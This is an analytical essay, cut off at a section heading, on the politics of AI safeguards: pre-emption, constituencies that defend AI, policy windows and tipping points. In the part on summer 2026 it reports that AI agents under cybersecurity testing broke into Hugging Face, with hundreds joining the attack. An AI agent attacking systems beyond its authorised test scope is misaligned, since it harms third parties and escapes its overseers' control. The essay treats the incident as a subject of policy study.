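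The law firm Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) that the president's order and the task force remain in place after the election, and that the new majorities are too small to override a veto. It also warns that supporters of pre-emption could attach it to a bill that the outgoing Congress must pass before January.

So far this is mixed evidence for the blocking argument. Powerful people have tried to bar later safeguards, which supports the argument, but they have mostly failed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. However, voters, governors and state legislators still have the leverage that they would lose if the argument is right, so their success in 2026 is weak evidence of what they could do without it.

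The White House has also stopped a state bill without using a pre-emption law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate majority leader opposing it. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back next session.

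## Groups that come to depend on AI and resist reform

So far, most of the organised opposition to AI rules has come from AI companies, their investors and politicians who agree with them. As AI spreads, people outside the industry could join them, such as employers who have laid off their staff or users who are fond of a chatbot. Any such group is a constituency, meaning it gains from an arrangement and will defend it politically.

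### How a policy creates its own defenders

After the American Civil War, Congress gave pensions to Union veterans. Once lawmakers made the pensions more generous, the veterans organised and demanded further increases. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) uses this as an example of policy feedback, in which a policy changes the politics that decide its future.

A policy can also make it easier for groups to organise. Sweden let trade unions run unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union. AARP, the main American lobby for older people, attracted members partly by selling them health insurance.

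Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such personal reasons matter. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and give 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost. But each company would hire lobbyists to save $200 million, while few people would write a letter for $20 they would get whether they wrote or not. Small groups with a lot at stake therefore tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake, unless the large group can offer its members something outsiders don't get.

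Feedback can also turn people against a policy. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulations that applied to many industries, and American executives responded by forming or reviving organisations that lobbied for business as a whole. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, call feedback "contingent, conditional, and contested" and note that some policies that once looked locked in have eroded.

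Eric Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed six American reforms after they became law. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008) explains that these reforms were for the general public and that no powerful interest group supported them. The same is true of many safeguards for human influence. Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* describes what happened to the six reforms. In 1986 Congress abolished many tax breaks to pay for lower rates, but its members still had the same reasons to grant new breaks. By 2005 they had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform. Congress also cut farm subsidies in 1996 but had restored them by 2002, after crop prices fell.

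Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and new airlines with no interest in bringing it back entered the market. A trading scheme for the pollution that causes acid rain also lasted. It gave power companies allowances they could sell, so repealing it would have cost them money. Six cases can't establish a general law, but they suggest that reformers should ask who would lose if a later legislature repealed the reform.

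### Who would lose from an AI reform

AI developers and their investors are closest to Olson's small group. They have paid for models and data centres in advance, and a reform that slowed adoption would reduce their return. They can fund candidates, hire lobbyists, sue a state or threaten to leave it.

If a rule required human staff, firms that had replaced theirs with AI would have to hire and train people again, and the loss of skill inside the firm would slow them down. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered quality. A firm that can still rehire like this has little reason to fight such a rule. One that has lost that ability would probably fight it through a trade association and warn of higher prices. Competitors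 that had kept their staff might support the rule because it would cost them less.

A government that relies on AI for revenue or services can resist reform by not proposing it. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres and gets around a third of its local revenue from them. But in 2025 it ended automatic approval of new ones, so dependence on this scale doesn't prevent every reform. The existing data centres still pay tax, though, and closing them would be a much harder decision.

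Savers own shares in AI companies mostly through pension and index funds. Suppose someone has $100,000 in a fund with 30% in these companies, and a reform lowers the companies' value by 10%. The saver loses $3,000. For a saver earning $50,000 a year, the reform is still worthwhile if it lowers their chance of losing a year's pay by more than six percentage points. A retired saver has no pay to protect and would notice only the loss. Savers rarely organise, but politicians pay attention to falling markets.

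Users who are attached to an AI companion would lose something that money can't easily replace. They live far apart, but they can find each other online and cancel their subscriptions. In 2025, they made OpenAI reverse a decision within about a day.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which many people used for company and conversation. These users complained online that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. The following week he promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

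There were many of these users, but each cared a great deal, so Olson's point that large groups struggle to organize barely applied. Complaining took a few minutes, and OpenAI still had the model and could easily restore it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that its newer models included much of what people liked about it. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

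The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because people on the free version could no longer choose GPT-4o. But the group had probably stopped growing, since new ChatGPT users started with a newer model and few had a chance to become attached to the old one. Whether or not OpenAI planned it, letting existing users keep the model for a while as new users started on another made the final removal easier. A government withdrawing an AI service could do the same.

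OpenAI wanted to remove the model, so the users had no powerful ally. If a legislature banned a profitable companion feature, the company would side with the users. It could pay for a campaign, and the users could tell legislators what they were about to lose.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 congressional elections, AI money went mainly through two networks of super PACs, American campaign committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the rival network, Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds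 that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
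| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

A tracker that Stan cites counts only $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The networks' own totals are probably higher because they include state races and other costs.

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, and was running in a Democratic primary in New York City. Sledge analyzed federal filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on this race. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Many OpenAI employees protested the attack on Bores, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

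Both networks then mostly avoided close races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

It is hard to tell how much the money achieved. Leading the Future's 41 winners were mostly in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Months before the primary, Leicht (2026) predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Bores would probably lose simply because the field was crowded. Graham lost in a year when Republicans did badly across the country. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

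Some of these donors gave much more outside the two networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total at $116 million, mainly for Republicans. Elon Musk spent over $445 million. They had other aims as well, so counting all of this as AI spending would be misleading.

The industry can block a law without being popular. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 of the 100 senators can stop it, so money that only buys access to a few senators could still be well spent.

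### Constituencies against AI

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some towns there banned data centres outright, and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts, which rules out the largest AI sites. The industry's one clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

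More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also reports a campaign group's claim that the industry and its allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, but the local campaigns clearly did not need to match the industry's spending.

Olson's argument helps to explain this. People who live beside a data centre put up with its noise and worry about their water and electricity bills, while its users are spread all over the world. Here the opponents are the group with a lot at stake. Opponents in one town also make it easier for the next to organise. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes how a coalition that includes lawyers helped more than a dozen Ohio communities write their ballot measures.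 The coalition now plans to help more towns and is collecting signatures for a state constitutional ban on large data centres. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce warns that communities will lose jobs and tax revenue.

However, projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead. National Law Review also predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable, because the limits protect them from new competitors. Their owners may therefore defend the limits.

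Some workers have organised as well. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days, and their union later won a contract that restricts port automation.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. Raine had been using GPT-4o, the model that other users had just fought to keep. By 2026 candidates from both parties were campaigning on children's use of chatbots, as well as on jobs and electricity bills, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

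In 2026 opposition to AI seems to have grown faster than support for it. In an NBC exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and Leading the Future lost donors. But much of this opposition is to data centres. A town can ban them and still have a welfare office that uses AI instead of caseworkers, because the computers can be in another state. If AI companies paid for their own power and kept household bills down, some of the opposition might fade.

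People who depend on AI are also harder to count. Their number grows with each deployment, and most have no reason to speak up until someone proposes taking the system away. GPT-4o's users were hardly visible as a group until they lost it. The opposition may therefore be ahead now but fall behind later. Researchers could test this by estimating every year how many people would gain or lose from one specific rule, such as a requirement to keep human caseworkers, and by how much.

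### Giving safeguards their own defenders

Reformers can use policy feedback too. Pierson expected this feedback to matter most where few groups had organised yet, because a small early advantage tends to grow. He also pointed out that different policies with the same goal can create different constituencies. For example, a government can raise farmers' incomes by buying their crops or by sending them money, and each method would give different groups a reason to defend it.

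Auditors could become a constituency for AI regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independent audits among the requirements of the FRONTIER Act. If the bill passed, audit firms would hire specialists and earn fees, so they would oppose its repeal. But they would also want to please the companies that paid them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

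Pierson also describes how regulators can be captured when they need information and skilled staff that only the industry has, which gives the industry influence over their decisions. This is especially likely with AI, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most advanced models.

If a law made developers liable for harm and required them to buy insurance, insurers could come to defend it. They would earn premiums and, because they would have to pay for accidents, would want developers to be careful. But a claim needs a victim and an amount. Nobody could file a claim because a government had slowly lost interest in its citizens, so insurance suits accidents better than structural risks.

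People who receive an AI dividend would be the largest group. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, and two years later Mike Dunleavy became governor after promising to restore it in full. An AI dividend might be just as hard to cut, and its recipients would also have a reason to oppose any rule that lowered AI profits, including rules meant to protect their own influence. A fund for workers that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July has a similar weakness, because its money would come from AI data centres.

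Requiring the welfare ministry to keep its caseworkers avoids this problem, since caseworkers gain nothing from AI profits. They also have a workplace, often a union, and skills they want to keep using. But they might defend their number of posts even if claimants had to wait longer, so the ministry should publish how quickly and accurately caseworkers decide claims.

Beneficiaries also need to notice that they are better off. In 1988 Congress expanded health cover for older Americans and charged them for it. Many wealthier pensioners already had such cover, and their protests led Congress to repeal the law almost immediately.

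### Acting while dependence is still forming

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person and forms an emotional relationship with the user. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave a companion, and tell users before withdrawing a service. OpenAI had failed to give such notice with GPT-4o in August 2025. The draft would also have barred companies from designing a service to replace social contact or make people addicted.

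According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026), the two Chinese technology companies, among the country's largest, decided to switch off some human-like agents ahead of new rules. Some users had presumably already become attached to these agents, so the rules came late for them, though in time for people who had not yet started using one.

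The Chinese government can ignore protests and company lobbying more easily than an elected government can, so its rules are weak evidence of how hard it would be to pass similar ones elsewhere. But California passed a narrower law on companion chatbots in October 2025, which suggests that elected legislatures can also act at this stage.

It is too soon to know whether either set of rules makes people less dependent. Even if the rules do reduce dependence, they may lack defenders. Someone who never becomes dependent on a companion won't know that a rule prevented it, and so has no reason to campaign to keep the rule. Parents may be the most likely to campaign, because they can worry about a child who is not yet attached.

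## Policy windows for risks that build up slowly

Parents who worry about AI companions may campaign for years before a legislature considers their proposal, because legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time. A policy window is a short period in which legislators are unusually likely to adopt a particular proposal. Windows often open after disasters, but a risk that builds up slowly may never cause a disaster.

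### How windows open and shut

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after about 240 interviews, mostly about American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and slowly get their colleagues used to them. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what officials are willing to do.

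A policy window opens when something changes in the problem or politics stream, and someone then has to join all three streams before it closes. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they often have a solution before they have a problem to attach it to. For example, supporters of urban public transport presented it first as a cure for congestion, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that preparation matters so much because attention shifts quickly between issues, while workable proposals take a long time to develop.

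Suppose the welfare ministry's AI system fails for a week and nobody receives any benefits. A legislator who already has a bill requiring the ministry to keep caseworkers might get it passed within months. One who starts drafting after the failure may finish when other legislators have turned to other issues.

Windows also close when sympathetic officials leave, or when a first attempt fails and nobody wants to spend more time on the issue. A weak measure can use up the chance to pass a stronger one, because people may believe they have dealt with the problem.

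### Disasters and bursts of change

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how disasters open policy windows. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and the next year Congress passed an oil pollution law after more than a decade of failed bills. Hurricanes had less effect in Birkland's account, partly because few organised groups were ready to use them to push for new policy.

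In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy usually stays nearly the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short burst, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Congress leaves most subjects to small groups of specialists who tend to agree with each other. When a subject attracts wider attention, people with other views join in, and they may take it to a court, a state government or another committee.

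American nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s, a few officials and legislators who favoured it controlled the policy. Opponents later turned to licensing hearings, courts and the states, and press coverage became more hostile. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often treat as the turning point.

Cairney and Jones point out that Kingdon expected specialists to need time to accept a new idea, whereas Baumgartner and Jones thought a radical idea could sometimes skip this stage if its supporters found an institution less committed to the existing policy. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, someone who wants to protect human caseworkers might do better in a state legislature than among federal AI specialists.

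### How well researchers have tested the theory

Kingdon's theory is popular but has rarely been tested well. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, mainly from another expert's list of promising recent work, and found only three that clearly stated and tested hypotheses. A larger review they cite found 311 applications of the theory since 2000, of which 39 clearly stated hypotheses.

One of the three tests, a study of violence prevention in Texas schools, contradicted part of the theory. The same people helped identify problems and design solutions, so those two streams were not separate. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) argues that the metaphor's flexibility is a weakness, because most researchers use it without defining it precisely. If almost any reform can count as three streams meeting, the theory can't predict much.

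Michael Howlett used Canadian data to compare policy windows that follow regular events, such as elections, with windows that open at random, and found that the regular ones were far more common. This is one study of one country, but if the result holds elsewhere, people working on slow risks can plan for elections, budgets and the expiry of old laws instead of waiting for a disaster.

### A risk without a disaster

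Gradual disempowerment fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event badly, because it is slow and affects whole populations at once. Many of its steps also look like improvements, such as faster decisions on welfare claims.

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that job losses could follow the same pattern. Consulting and software firms would hire slightly fewer people each year, online work would decline a little, and new companies would create fewer jobs, but no town would suddenly lose its factory. By the time enough people had lost work to form a political force, much of the harm that good policy could have prevented would already have happened.

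A large change can easily escape notice if it happens slowly. Suppose the number of jobs in an occupation falls by 0.3% a month, and the monthly survey that counts them is only accurate to within 1%. Each month's fall would be too small for the survey to detect reliably, but after ten years 30% of the jobs would be gone. A statistics office that compared each figure with the starting level could report a 10% fall after about three years.

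Public attention could also arrive without better information. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects people to blame AI for unemployment, whatever its cause, once AI job losses become a major political issue. Politicians might then act strongly during an ordinary recession and do little during a boom, even if AI was replacing more people during the boom.

### Slow problems that did get action

Governments have acted on slow problems before. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but there was little international action until the late 1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Satellite maps of the "hole" made the problem easy to picture. Governments signed the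 Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole.

The ozone hole worked partly as a focusing event, although the damage had built up over years. Scientists found it by tracking an indicator they had measured at the same place since the 1950s. The Montreal Protocol required regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten the limits without ratifying a new treaty each time. They first agreed to halve CFC production, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

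The politics of acid rain changed more than the evidence did. American bills to control it failed throughout the 1980s, and their opponents included the Senate's Democratic leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, where acid rain fell, replaced Byrd as leader, and the new president, George H. W. Bush, had promised to act. Economists at an environmental group also had a plan for trading pollution allowances, and Congress adopted a version of it in 1990.

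Ageing populations strain public pensions slowly, but reform in the United States had a deadline because US law requires retirement benefits to be paid from a dedicated fund. In early 1983 the fund was months away from being unable to pay them in full. Congress raised taxes, delayed an increase in benefits, and raised the future retirement age, a change people would not feel until about two decades later. The deadline did not lead to early action, though. Officials have warned for years about another shortfall in the 2030s, and Congress has yet to fix it.

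A court case can also force a decision. In 2015 a Dutch court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country's supreme court upheld the order in 2019, ruling that the government had a duty to protect its citizens' human rights. In 2020 another Dutch court stopped the government from using software to detect likely welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not protect privacy enough. Claimants could perhaps bring similar cases against the welfare ministry, but they would need to show that it had broken a law, and no law requires a state to stay dependent on its citizens.

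AI policy has no equivalent of the ozone measurements. There is no agreed measure of human influence, and a fall in labour's share of income could have causes other than AI. A legislature could still choose an imperfect indicator and require itself to hold a vote if the figure fell below a set level. Regulators adopted a similar trigger for large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. A duty to vote would be weaker than these automatic requirements, but it would give reformers a policy window without a disaster having to happen first.

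### The summer and autumn of 2026

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of these ideas. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

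The intrusion met most of Birkland's conditions because it was sudden, rare and a sign that worse harm was possible. Few people outside the company felt its effects, but it gave politicians an example to use. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján cited the July tests, among other incidents, when he asked in September for a special committee on AI. Another senator had made a similar request two weeks earlier.

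Congress had several AI bills by then. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of the proposals to advance. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window before the November elections was essentially shut.

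On 16 September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to speed up a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to install a shutdown switch under their own control. He used a procedure that any one senator can stop, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul feared that the rule would reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could delay action.

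Paul's point about the breadth of the bill and Kennedy's point about delay were both reasonable. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had attracted attention, but the Senate had no proposal that enough people accepted. Kennedy's switch would also do little about dependence, since a welfare ministry with no caseworkers left would soon ask for its model to be restored.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. It may still be useful, since companies that invite auditors in will find it harder to say later that audits are impossible. But Kingdon's account suggests a danger that officials will treat the accord as the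 solution and stop working on laws. That had not happened by early December, when members of both parties were still discussing bills.

New York, California and Colorado had written their AI rules before July, so the intrusion cannot have prompted them. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Californian and Colorado rules, which cover automated decisions, take effect on the same date, according to National Law Review.

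California's rules come closest to addressing a structural risk. They apply when a business lets software replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. They give the business a reason to keep a skilled person involved, because it can avoid some of the duties if that person understands the software's output and has the authority to overrule it. The rules do not cover public bodies such as a welfare ministry.

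### The November elections and the January agenda

Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the exit poll NBC commissioned called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Lau and colleagues say the same result covered AI as well as data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one.

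These figures are easy to overinterpret. An August survey asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports the reasons they gave in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. Few voters seem to have been thinking about whether governments would continue to need them. In Kingdon's terms, the elections changed the politics stream but did not settle which problem the new Congress should solve.

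NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* lists three main areas in the Democrats' plans: electricity bills, independent safety assessments of advanced models, and liability when AI causes harm. According to National Law Review, investigations are likely to come first, and House Democrats have asked five leading companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Republican senator Ted Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

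Most of the measures under discussion deal with acute risks, where a particular system does identifiable harm.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Acute or structural? |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's shutdown switch | Blocked in September | Acute: one system out of control |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Acute: controls and audits at AI companies |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January | Acute: dangerous failures of advanced models |
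| California's rules on automated decisions | Take effect on 1 January | Partly structural: a reason to keep human judgement |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Acute: catastrophic incidents |
| CLAIM Act, on developers' liability | Discussion draft | Acute: harm to someone who can sue |
| Taxes on AI and data centres | A priority for Democratic tax writers | Potentially structural: affects the tax base |
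| Special committee on AI | Undecided | Could cover both |

The tax proposals are easy to overlook because few people think of them as AI safety measures. One, described in National Law Review, would roll back bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. A company that replaces workers with machines can therefore lower its tax bill, while the government also loses tax on wages. Ending bonus depreciation would slightly weaken the incentive to replace workers. New taxes on AI could have the opposite effect if they made the government more dependent on AI profits.

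A special committee could give structural risks a regular place on the agenda. Luján's letter mentioned labour, financial markets and communications as well as security. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose such a panel in the House because they want to protect their own authority. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this kind of resistance from specialists who control a subject. A new bipartisan group of House members plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, but that would not help with structural risks that build up without a malfunction.

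Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would normally need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Democrats also disagree about licences, liability and taxes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance to pass lighter rules. According to National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach without a major AI incident, which suggests that July's intrusion was not major enough.

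So far, Howlett's finding looks about right. The July intrusion gave senators a stronger argument but had not led to a federal law by December. The scheduled election changed who would control the committees and the timetable. It did not produce a law by itself either, and it is too soon to know whether the January window will lead to anything lasting.

### Whether to prepare for a crisis

Some people who work on AI policy hope for a warning shot, an incident serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, think governments should prepare for a crisis, though they don't hope for one. They argue that competition between the United States and China leaves little chance of a binding global agreement in normal times. A crisis could change that by making inaction more damaging and weakening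 the usual vetoes.

Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety agreements, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08. The response to the financial crisis relied heavily on central banks, finance ministries and an existing forum of regulators, so governments did not have to build everything from scratch. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules even though the crisis had hurt them. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend writing treaty texts in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving public AI safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency. They want governments to define in advance when emergency powers can be used and to keep those powers under democratic control.

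This is good advice for acute risks, but it doesn't work well for structural ones. Nearly all the crises Wilkinson and colleagues imagine are sudden, such as a failure at several AI providers at once. They also think the financial crisis encouraged cooperation because it hurt all the major economies in similar ways. Gradual disempowerment could make some governments and companies richer for years while other people lost influence, so those with the most power might not see a crisis.

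Their account does allow one exception, which is that a sudden shock can expose a slow problem. For example, a recession might reveal that a government can no longer raise much money from taxing wages. Reformers could then push for change even though AI had not caused the recession.

Leicht doubts that shocks will help much. He argues that near-misses rarely make headlines, and that investigators may take so long to trace a cyberattack or an epidemic to AI that the policy window closes first. A minor harm could also become famous before a more important one. He compares this to the Maginot Line, which France strengthened in the 1930s against the kind of attack it had faced in the First World War, and which German forces went around in 1940. A scandal over fake videos might similarly produce rules on fake videos, and politicians would already have chosen sides by the time of the next shock.

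The July intrusion partly supports and partly contradicts this. OpenAI concluded within days, not years, that its agents were probably responsible. The incident also drew attention although it did little visible harm to the public. But the measures politicians discussed afterwards mostly concerned agents escaping control, much as Leicht would have predicted. None of the main proposals addressed whether public offices could work without AI.

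Leicht supports preparation, including better methods for tracing harm to AI and alliances with unions and other groups that could suddenly become influential. He also recommends treating two kinds of issues differently. Large-scale redistribution, such as support for people who lose their jobs, needs public pressure, so advocates should give politicians workable ideas before that pressure arrives. Rules that need technical precision should get little public attention while experts and legislators negotiate a compromise.

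This second piece of advice is uncomfortable when applied to safeguards for human influence, because the public would have to wait for a say over rules meant to protect its influence. Leicht admits that the democratic objection troubles him, but answers that elected representatives should have a chance to produce something for voters to judge. His answer is fair for a technical standard on model testing, but less convincing for a decision about whether public services should keep human staff, which most people can understand and which will affect them directly.

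Preparing for several kinds of window would also reduce the risk of waiting for the wrong one. Supporters of public transport did not rewrite their whole plan when attention moved from congestion to energy. Similarly, a system failure, a wave of lay-offs or a routine budget review could each create an opening for a bill requiring the welfare ministry to keep caseworkers. The bill's supporters would need to update its staffing figures every year, because a bill written for a ministry with a thousand caseworkers would be little use once only fifty remained.

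## Social tipping points and small interventions with large effects

The bill's supporters could also start with one state. If that state required its welfare agency to keep caseworkers, other states might copy it one after another, or none might. A social tipping point is a threshold beyond which a social change spreads by itself. People who want a large change but have few resources would like to find one. Simple models show how these thresholds arise and why people rarely see them in advance.

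### Two nearly identical crowds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

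If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a radical crowd in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

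The same reasoning applies to strikes, votes, new technologies and anything else that becomes safer or more useful as others join. If a share r of the group has joined, the next round includes everyone whose threshold is r or less. Granovetter wrote the share of people in that next round as F(r), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Researchers who surveyed only the average threshold could not find that point.

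The same result can occur when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about 6 people riot, and if it is just over 12.2, nearly all of them do. The outcome here depends on how much people's thresholds differ, whereas in Arthur's market it depended on the order in which people arrived.

A campaign can therefore waste its effort on the wrong people. In the second crowd, persuading the fifty most reluctant people to lower their thresholds to 3 would change nothing, but persuading one of the two people with threshold 2 to lower theirs to 1 would start the full riot.

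Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. They simulated crowds with the bell-curve thresholds above, but let each person act against their threshold about 3% of the time on average. Without these errors, about a quarter of the crowds of 100 rioted almost unanimously and the rest stalled. With them, every crowd was rioting within 25 rounds. Someone whose threshold is one more than the number of people rioting still has about a 45% chance of joining in any given round, so a gap of one rarely stops a riot from spreading.

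Groups of ten remained unpredictable even with the errors. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so whether they all adopt some safety practice could depend on one of them. The habits of millions of users probably depend less on any one person.

### How large a committed minority has to be

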